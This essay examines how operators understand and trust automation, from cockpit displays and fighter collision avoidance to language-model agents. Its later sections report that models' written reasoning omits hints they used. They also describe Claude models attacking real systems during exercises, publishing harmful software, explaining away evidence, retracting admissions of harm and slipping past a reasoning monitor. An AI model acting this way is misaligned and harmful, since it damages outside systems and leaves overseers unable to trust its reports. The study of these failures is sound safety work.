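Car designers have a harder job in one respect, because drivers aren't trained on each model as pilots are on each aircraft type. In *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (2019), Oliver Carsten and Marieke Martens set six aims for a car's interface. It should help the driver understand what the automation can do and whether it is on, encourage the right amount of trust, keep the driver's attention at a suitable level, minimise surprises, make the driver comfortable, and be easy to use. These aims can conflict, as in Koo's driving simulator, where the safest drivers felt worst.

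### Spreading the explanation over time

Nobody could take in everything an automated system can show. The MD-11's 289 rules would fill many screens, and Vakil's pilots ignored useful predictions that were already in front of them. Designers can filter the information, but then the system has to select what the operator needs to know, and it may select wrongly for the same reason it needs supervising.

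In *Displaced Interactions in Human-Automation Relationships* (2018), the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller suggests a different solution, which is to move some of the explaining to a time when people can absorb it. Before the work starts, the person and the system can agree on plans, and the person can learn how the system usually responds. Afterwards, they can go over what it did and why. The system then needs to communicate much less during the work, because a short message can refer to something the operator already understands.

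Airline crews brief before a flight, use short standard phrases during it, and often discuss it afterwards. Similarly, a phrase like LATE DESCENT means far more to a pilot who studied the vertical modes the night before.

Feary's experiment roughly shows how much advance explanation helps without a good display. On the questions about the current situation, training alone raised the average score from 65% to 70%, and the new FMA raised it to 80%. The study was too small to separate these effects precisely, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence about inert knowledge and the classroom warning that failed to help the Asiana pilot. People have to remember what they were taught when they need it, and a display can prompt them.

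An explanation given afterwards comes too late for the event itself, but it could still be worthwhile after the many surprises that end harmlessly. If the crew who flew the faulty 737 MAX the day before the Lion Air crash had received even a basic account of what had moved the trim, the captain's log entry might have led the engineer to check a different part of the aircraft.

### What the rules require

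Certification rules for large airliners address the three questions in general terms. Section 25.1302, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted in 2007 and the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2013, covers equipment that the flight crew use. Any behaviour of the equipment that matters to the operation must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene in a way that suits the task. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to tell how their actions have affected the aircraft.

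A related rule, section 25.1329, requires autopilots and similar systems to indicate the current mode, any armed modes and any changes of mode. The position of a switch doesn't count as an indication. The rule also requires designers to minimise confusion about how the system behaves.

Taken literally, "predictable and unambiguous" would rule out the altitude-capture design that Rushby analysed, in which two aircraft with identical displays respond differently to the same entry. But the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to run a formal check like Rushby's. They can show compliance in other ways, including simulator evaluations with pilots, which can easily miss a rare sequence of events. Many aircraft also predate the rule, including the 777, which entered service in 1995. A new version of an old type can often keep the earlier requirements for the parts that haven't changed.

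EASA's 2024 concept paper on systems that use machine learning separates AI that assists a person (level 1) from "human-AI teaming" (level 2), which it divides into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the person reach the person's own goal under a fixed division of tasks, and the two don't need a shared awareness of the situation. In collaboration, they work towards a shared goal, adjust their strategy and tasks as they go, and have to share their understanding of the situation. In the terms used for human crews, only collaboration requires common ground that both parties keep up to date.

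The paper also covers when a system should explain itself and in how much detail. It was non-binding guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Boeing may be moving in the same direction. *Boeing's new cockpit design*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, reprints a trade article by John Persinos. According to the article, Boeing's watchword since the MCAS accidents has been "explainable automation", meaning that pilots should be able to trace, understand and easily override every automatic action. New displays would combine data from several sensors and give crews fewer warnings, in order of priority and with some context. The article attributes these aims to unnamed engineers and reports no tests with pilots, so it is weak evidence of what Boeing will install.

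Combining the sensor readings could have helped the crew of Lion Air flight 610, but it would also leave more of the diagnosis to the machine. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions argues that pilots will want to see which sources the system has combined, its confidence level and what to do if it is wrong. Pilots now check a doubtful instrument against independent ones, such as airspeed against pitch and thrust. If the new displays hid the separate readings, a crew could not catch a mistake in the combined message.

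## When answers lead to well-placed trust

A crew who can't check a combined reading against the separate sensors still have to decide how far to trust it. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or following a recommendation. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. A pilot may trust the autopilot but fly by hand because setting it up would take too long, or may use it despite distrusting it because there is too much else to do.

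People can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse means relying on automation when it isn't up to the job. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept following a faulty navigation system for more than a day, until the ship ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

### How trust can fit a system

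Lee and See describe the fit between a person's trust and a system in three ways. Calibration is whether trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, so a person with poor resolution trusts a very good system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system (functional specificity) and adjusts that trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment (temporal specificity).

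The pilot flying Asiana flight 214 believed that the autothrottle was "always working". This belief was reasonable for its speed mode but wrong for its HOLD mode, so his trust lacked functional specificity. People can trust more selectively. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. Joseph Lyons, who studies trust in automation for the US Air Force, said his team found no sign that the unreliable drone lowered the pilots' trust in the others. It did add to their workload, and Lyons cautioned that this was a single study.

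Trust can rest on three grounds, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Wiener's questions inform all of them, though not one for one:

| Ground for trust | What it concerns | Question that informs it | Example from flight 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does and how well it has done it | "What is it doing?" | The airspeed was falling below its target |
| Process | How the system works and whether that suits the situation | "Why is it doing that?" | The autothrottle doesn't control speed in HOLD |
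| Purpose | What the designers built it for | "Why?", in the sense of "what is this for?" | The low-speed alert was for cruising flight |

Answering "What will it do next?" draws on knowledge of both performance and process. Lee and See list predictability under performance, because a person can often extrapolate from what a system did before, as the crew who flew the faulty 737 MAX the day before it crashed did. Predicting what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation takes some knowledge of how it works.

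None of the three questions is about how often the system is right. A pilot could know the current mode, the rule behind it and the next mode change, and still follow an autopilot that is working from a bad sensor. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system also needs to know how reliable it is, and one overall figure may not be enough.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in condition A and 60% in condition B, and the two conditions are equally common. An operator working alone is right 75% of the time in both.

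| Strategy | Right in A | Right in B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rely on the system | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always rely on it | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Rely on it only in A | 95% | 75% | 85% |

Always relying on the system is only 2.5 percentage points better than never relying on it. Relying on it only in A adds another 7.5 points. An operator who knows that the system is right 77.5% of the time has well-calibrated trust on average, but if they go by that figure, they will also rely on the system in B, where they would do better alone.

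The operator doesn't have to recognise the condition perfectly. Suppose they identify it correctly a fraction *q* of the time, equally often in A and B, and rely on the system whenever they think they are in A. Their overall success rate is then 67.5% plus 17.5% times *q*, which is better than always relying on the system if *q* is above four sevenths (about 57%). A fairly rough cue is therefore worth having, but a cue no better than a coin toss gives 76.25%, slightly worse than always relying on the system.

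The gain also depends on how good the operator is. An operator who is right 55% of the time should rely on the system in both conditions, and one who is right 97% of the time should rely on it in neither, so knowing the condition would help neither of them. Operators also have to judge their own ability. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the classic model of delegation, in which people hand over a task when they trust the automation more than they trust themselves. If the operator who is right 75% of the time believed they were right only half the time, they would also hand over the cases in B and gain nothing from recognising them.

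### Showing pilots the system's confidence

Two simulator experiments on aircraft icing came close to this situation. Ice on either the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the problem can make it worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with the display that gave commands, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

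*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) followed up by testing whether pilots could avoid that problem if they knew when to doubt the aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and help them handle it. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, like an operator who knows the 77.5% figure. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

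Pilots who saw how the aid's confidence changed had significantly fewer stalls from icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals suggest that these pilots treated the aid's advice as provisional and kept comparing it with how the aircraft behaved, which would be an example of temporal specificity.

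The experiment compared updated confidence with a fixed average, so it doesn't establish that the aid was better than no aid. The approach also depends on the confidence being accurate. A system whose confidence stays high when it is wrong gives the pilot no warning. The original MCAS, for instance, used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a confidence display based on that reading alone would have had no second reading to compare it with.

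### A system that pilots rely on in advance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. Its designers intended it for pilots who have blacked out under high acceleration or lost track of which way is up. A live confidence display would be useless to an unconscious pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, so they usually decide whether to rely on it well before the emergency.

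The designers ranked three aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. To meet the second, they had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Pilots usually pulled up shortly before the last moment when a maximum-effort pull-up would still clear the ground. If the system acted between those two moments, pilots wouldn't regard it as a nuisance.

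In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its wings-level pull-up was the manoeuvre they would have made themselves. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as the system gets closer to acting, which helped pilots anticipate when it would act. In Lee and See's terms, the pilots' trust rested mostly on performance and partly on process.

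Pilots can answer "what will it do next?" by looking at the arrowheads, but Lyons and colleagues saw a risk that pilots could also use them to judge how low they can fly, and so fly more dangerously. The system's high reliability could have a similar effect. Engineers designed it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record, and a pilot who takes that as a guarantee may use the safety system as a combat tool.

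Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and concluded that they generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately. The pilots remained sceptical to a healthy degree, blamed faults on hardware and credited the system for the lives it had saved. But Ho and colleagues also found that the anticipation cue could change how pilots flew.

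The system almost certainly works. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. The evidence about trust is weaker because it comes from interviews with pilots, with no comparison group. The saved aircraft show that pilots were right to leave the system on, but not that they understood where it would fail.

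### Explanations that persuade too well

Most recent experiments concern AI advice on individual decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 of them. In 20, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again, which lets researchers separate two abilities. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A count of how often people agree with the AI can't separate the two, and it rises when people follow the AI more, whether or not the advice is correct.

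Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies that found a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five that found a negative one and six that found no clear effect. Most of the methods that helped made people think, for example by requiring some effort before they could accept the advice or by offering a second opinion. Explanations that pointed to similar examples or to the features behind the advice had no effect, and in one study displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect either.

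That last result seems to contradict the icing experiment, but the studies differed in two ways that could matter. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, whereas McGuirl and Sarter used instructor pilots, and those pilots could also see whether their response to the ice was working. The tally is also a rough guide to what works, because it gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

An explanation can improve people's results without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined several kinds of data into one piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind. But the explanations made people follow the AI more overall, and the increase did not differ detectably between good and bad advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without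 explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a made-up case, an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. In every 100 decisions, people gain four correct answers and lose one. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanations would bring no net gain. Someone who saw only the first result could easily mistake it for evidence that explanations had taught people when to trust the AI.

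*Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without looking closely at their logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, so that they reduce disuse without causing as much misuse. The idea is sensible, but the system must know how much its user trusts it.

Fuller answers can also take up attention that people need for their work. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, had 45 people direct drones by voice in a fishing game that stood in for coordinating the crew of a naval patrol aircraft. When a drone couldn't drop its line, the least transparent version reported only "Error". The next added that the error was in deployment, and the fullest added that the drone was out of spotted bait. Participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased, and they neither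 fished better nor had better situation awareness. Mercado's participants, who had no such trouble, were comparing two plans on a screen, while Bond's had five drones to follow and a sea monster that blocked the drones' view.

### What people report and what they do

Researchers mostly can't test a display by asking people how much they trust the system, because trust ratings don't predict reliance well. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. They also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their use of the automation.

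*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study in which 17 US Army aviators handled four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it. They used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, but accepted more of its prompts when they were busier.

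The study had only 17 participants, so it could have missed a modest relationship, and trials of about five minutes gave them little time to learn how reliable the automation was. Using the automation equally at both levels of reliability may not have been a mistake. The aviators scored higher the more they used it, and in the worked example an operator who is right 55% of the time should rely on the system in both conditions.

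*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's reported reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. But people who follow advice often do not necessarily follow it at the right times. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI systems even though they distrusted them for inventing facts and being weak at mathematics, partly for social reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

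A tendency to trust automation is not necessarily a problem. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, while the others detected 18.7%. One possible explanation is that trusting people adjust their trust more readily when they get evidence.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, similarly argues that a high or low trust score can't establish good judgement. Researchers have to check whether a person's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance, and whether their actions suit the risk. Wang and six co-authors (2025) drew on more than 200 hours of test flights with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot to argue that models that treat trust as fixed don't capture how it changes during operations.

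### Testing the system yourself

A person can also get evidence by testing the system instead of waiting for it to fail. In 2013, the cognitive scientist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, including Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, proposed this approach and called it "active exploration for trusting". They argued that people trust a machine for certain tasks in certain circumstances and keep revising that trust, so designers cannot set it at a single level. In their view, people should therefore be able to probe the machine and learn where its competence ends.

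Probing can reveal a large weakness quickly. Suppose an operator suspects that a system does badly in condition B and gives it ten cases from B with known answers. A system that is right 60% of the time in B has less than a 1% chance of getting all ten right, while one that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance. One or two errors would be inconclusive, but several would be a strong warning.

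Rare failures are much harder to find. A system that fails once in every 1,000 uses on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without failing. The operator also has to vary the right thing. A pilot who tested the altitude-capture mode that Rushby analysed might have dialled 26,500, 27,500 and 25,500 feet, watched the aircraft go to each, and become confident in a rule that fails at 24,500.

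Pilots can't safely run most such tests with passengers on board, so they usually need a simulator or a test flight. A simulator has to reproduce the system's weaknesses accurately, including its response to faulty sensors. The Auto-GCAS test pilots had this kind of opportunity, and Lyons and colleagues recommend letting users see a system in action because that experience was so important to the pilots' trust. This supports Hoffman's proposal only indirectly, because there were no pilots without the experience to compare them with.

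Lee has since moved partly in the same direction. Chiou and Lee (2023) argue in *Trusting Automation* that calibration is too narrow a goal for increasingly capable automation, and that designers should pay more attention to how people and systems respond to each other. To get from 77.5% to 85% in the worked example, though, the operator still needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

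### Which answers help, and when

An answer can help operators judge when to trust a system only if it tends to differ when the system is wrong. An explanation that is just as fluent for bad advice as for good advice fails this test, however much people like it.

Telling operators the system's current confidence has the best direct evidence behind it, from the icing experiment. It should help when reliability varies, the system's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and the operator has a workable alternative and time to use it. If any of these conditions is missing, telling them may change nothing, even if the figure is accurate.

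Knowing a system's limits helps only if the operator can tell when one applies. Advance warnings did not help the Asiana pilot with HOLD or improve decisions in the storm-relief experiment. A warning that appears when the limit applies seems more promising than a briefing alone, though operators may learn the limit best by first encountering it in a simulator.

A system's reasons are most useful to people who know something the system doesn't, as Mercado's participants did. Other people can judge only whether the reasoning sounds convincing, and the experiments on AI advice suggest that giving them reasons makes them follow the system more without helping them notice its errors.

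Plans let operators compare what the system is about to do with what they want, even if they don't know how it works, as Vakil's display did for climbs that were too steep. A plan won't expose a false altitude reading if the system used the same reading to draw it. As the F-16 arrowheads show, pilots may use a good prediction to fly closer to the limit, so a test of such a display has to measure how they fly as well as whether they trust it.

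## Asking the questions of language-model agents

Someone who supervises a language-model agent can ask it why it did something, whereas a pilot has to work out why the autopilot changed mode. A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, and an agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists planning, self-explanation and sustained interaction among the features of these agents.

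A user instructs an agent in ordinary language, and a small change of wording can alter what it does, so there is no short list of modes to learn. The user therefore relies heavily on what the agent writes about its work, which can be fluent but false. The user can read a plan before the agent acts, but the plan may not be a good one. Even an accurate summary may come too late, such as after the agent has emailed the wrong customer.

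### Checking what the user meant

Ordinary language leaves a lot out, so an agent sometimes has to ask what the user meant before it starts. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model did this. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections. In the first, one person supported someone who was upset; in the second, one taught another English; and in the third, one tried to persuade another to give to charity. Each time this person, the "expert", was due to speak, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then in wide use, write the next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled both the human and machine messages.

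They counted three kinds of message: clarifications, which ask what the other person meant; acknowledgements, such as "I see", which only signal understanding; and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood. Clarifications and follow-ups look alike, but a question that sounds odd with "OK" in front of it is probably a clarification.

| Share of the expert's messages | Human | GPT-3.5 |
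|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-ups | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Emotional support: acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Emotional support: clarifications | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching: follow-ups | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Teaching: acknowledgements | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Teaching: clarifications | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion: follow-ups | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Persuasion: acknowledgements | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Persuasion: clarifications | 0.3% | 0% |

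GPT-3.5 also rarely asked at the points where the human expert had asked. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the expert averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost 0 for clarifications. Two people given the emotional-support conversations agreed at only about 0.38, so there is no single right moment to ask, but the model's agreement was much lower.

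Part of the cause was training. Developers commonly train a model to follow instructions, then adjust it towards the kind of answer raters prefer. When Shaikh and colleagues repeated both stages on an open model, the first made no detectable difference to how well its grounding matched people's, and the second steadily worsened the match. In the second stage's data, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, against 18.4% of rejected ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions worked poorly. Follow-up questions rose to 42% of its messages in the emotional-support conversations, well above the human rate, and it still asked for clarification in the wrong places.

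*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines three sets of logs from real use. Two came from chat services running on OpenAI models, and the third came from conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users of the chat services asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2%. The paper concludes that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but this compares the models with users, who have a different role in the conversation. The people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the study gives no sign that the models clarified less than a person doing the same job.

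Its other results are harder to explain away. Users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but when the assistant was a person, they asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistant. They restated or corrected their requests in about 23% of turns with the models and 7% with a person, although the tasks were not the same. In one service's logs, 12% of users' opening turns signalled a misunderstanding, and after such a turn the chance of another rose to 30%.

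The same team created RIFTS, a test built from 1,740 real requests, to see whether models ask questions when they should and not otherwise. Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 23% on average, where random choice would score 33%. They were right 96% of the time when a request needed no question and 2% of the time when it did. These scores depend on a program that predicted which requests would lead to trouble, but in general its predictions were not much better than chance. The team kept only requests where the prediction had come true, which helps, but one confused user doesn't prove that every user would have wanted a question.

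More recent agents do stop and ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, covers half a million sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments, which was also a problem with GPT-3.5. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the classifications.

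Asking a question does little good if the answer isn't retained. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a study in which 40 people each solved picture puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One partner knew the target pattern and the other had the pieces. Pairs got more puzzles right when the partner giving instructions could see the board. Without a shared view, clarifications and corrections fell, whereas two people usually make up for the loss by asking and correcting more. When one participant asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. In another pair, a person corrected the rotation of a piece and had to make the same correction in the next puzzle. The researchers suspect that people stopped trying because their efforts had no effect. They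 limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which newer models have surpassed.

Agents that keep a memory between sessions can mistake a proposal for an agreement. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches. The user changes the subject. Weeks later a pitch arrives and the assistant declines it. In Clark's terms, the assistant has treated its own presentation as if the user had accepted it.

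Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of long histories that differed only in whether the user had accepted such a proposal. An agent passed a pair if it acted in the accepted case and asked first in the other. The best of 16 combinations of model and memory system passed 23% of pairs, and models that had the entire history did no better. With fuller notes of its past proposals, one agent carried out ignored ones 53% of the time, up from 26%. Carrying out an ignored proposal is the familiar mistake of treating silence as confirmation. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped two models a good deal and left a third near zero. These were mostly small, cheap models, so the best current agents may well do better.

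### Following an agent at work

People who supervise an agent and ask "what is it doing?" and "what will it do next?" also have to decide when to check on it. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

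New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't wait for approval may also give its user more to interrupt, and we can't tell from the number of interruptions whether people caught the things that mattered. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

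Many users don't watch their agents continuously. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), four participants described running several agents at once, and one spoke of "skipping between conversations". An airline cockpit, by contrast, has two people for one aircraft. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a design for users who are mainly busy with something else. They can open a single view of the task at any time to see its state, change the goal or take control, and the agent's requests for attention lead to the same view.

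A plan lets the user check an agent's steps before it takes them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated setting. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Taking part in planning and execution let people repair faulty plans and catch errors, but it didn't make their trust match how well the agent had performed. The researchers think that plausible but wrong plans misled people. Taking part was also mentally demanding, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks left them with a worse plan than the agent's original.

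A traveller who knows the date of a meeting can check a proposed flight booking against it, much as pilots could check the path on Vakil's display. But someone who asks an agent to find out how to do an unfamiliar job can judge the plan only by whether it sounds sensible.

Progress summaries have a different weakness, because the agent that did the work also writes them. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 people who regularly used coding agents. The interviewees doubted the agents' summaries, which described actions without evidence that they had happened, and preferred to see recorded actions and results. The team then built VibeTrace, which draws those records as a branching diagram. It also lets the user go back to an earlier step and send the agent down a different path without losing the work done before that step.

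Twenty people answered questions about what agents had done in ten real coding sessions, and where and why the agents had gone wrong. They got 95% right using the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right using the ordinary text log, taking 100 seconds. The study didn't compare the diagram with a good summary, and it used excerpts of finished sessions rather than a running agent. One user's own project suggests that a record and a summary are useful for different things. He used the diagram to spot three errors in a long investigation, then looked for their cause in the agent's closing summary, which attributed them to a missing permission to write files.

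### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An annunciator's label is wired to the mode it reports, so HOLD lights up when the autothrottle is in HOLD. A wiring fault could break that link, and the pilot may misread the word, but the label doesn't depend on what sounds reasonable. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model. It can be correct, but it has no such direct connection to the cause of the behaviour.

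Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that process directly with much confidence, so researchers look for inconsistencies. For example, they may add a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to fit the hint but never mentions the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reports tests of this kind in which models did not always mention the hints they used. Researchers also cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on that text.

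Models trained to reason at length do better than ordinary models on such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that favoured reasoning models by a wide margin but used only one type of hint and one set of questions. Faithfulness also seems to vary with the task, so a good score on exam questions is weak evidence that a model will be faithful during a ten-hour job.

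Reasoning can mislead without containing a false statement if it leaves out the decisive factor. Some researchers therefore ask how well an observer could monitor a model from its reasoning, which is a separate question from faithfulness, and *Lie to Me* reports large differences between families of models. The reasoning may also be more faithful than the reply the user sees, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this divergence in open models. An operator who reads only the final message may therefore be reading the less reliable of the two.

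Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite all this. That seems right for some purposes, because a supervisor needs only text that tends to look different when something is going wrong, not a complete account of what drove each step. The incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026 are a hard case for this view, because the reasoning did look different but then gave reasons to dismiss the problem.

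### Models that explained away the real world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The people running the exercises had given each model a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The models did have access, because somebody had set up the environment wrongly. They worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, 15 outside machines installed it, and the model then got into a real security company's database.

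The humans put the first false belief, that this was a simulation, into the common ground, and a person in the same position would also have started by assuming it. The problem is that Mythos 5 kept the assumption as contrary evidence piled up. It wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that going ahead would not be acceptable if that were true, then concluded that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation.

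Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1%. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but the gap somewhat overstates the effect because the investigators asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original.

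The investigators also replayed the incident, stopping at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. This is as close as anyone has come to putting Wiener's questions to an agent in the middle of a failure, and the answers were poor guides:

- **They changed as the work went on.** Soon after the model had committed itself to publishing the software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real effect. By the time it published, almost none did.
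- **They changed with the audience.** The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the exchange as private, and in 13% otherwise.
- **They gave way under a second question.** When the model allowed some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. It stopped or cut back only 7% of the time.
- **They didn't predict what it would do.** At one point, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in roughly 45% of them either way.

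Telling the model outright that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route. In about a fifth of replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it because it shared a name with the fictional company. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. As in Wray and colleagues' air-defence example, similar-looking behaviour came from different gaps. The repair that worked on Opus 4.7 might not have worked on Mythos 5.

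Anthropic had made the supervisor's mistake too. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this claim, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One of its automated monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's reasoning. In later tests, monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

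It is unclear how far these findings generalise. The models had instructions to break into something and lacked the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single cause of the behaviour in training.

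### Which cockpit findings carry over

The lesson of the wrongly dialled altitude carries over best to language-model agents. An agent's account of its work needs checking against something the agent didn't write, such as a record of the files it changed or the messages it sent. The July mistake was a failure to check thoroughly enough.

Findings about human attention probably also apply to people working with language-model agents. Pilots miss changes they don't expect, and someone switching between several agents has less reason to expect any particular change. The rates at which pilots miss changes won't transfer, because they come from pilots using a familiar display, and an agent has no equivalent of a mode change to count.

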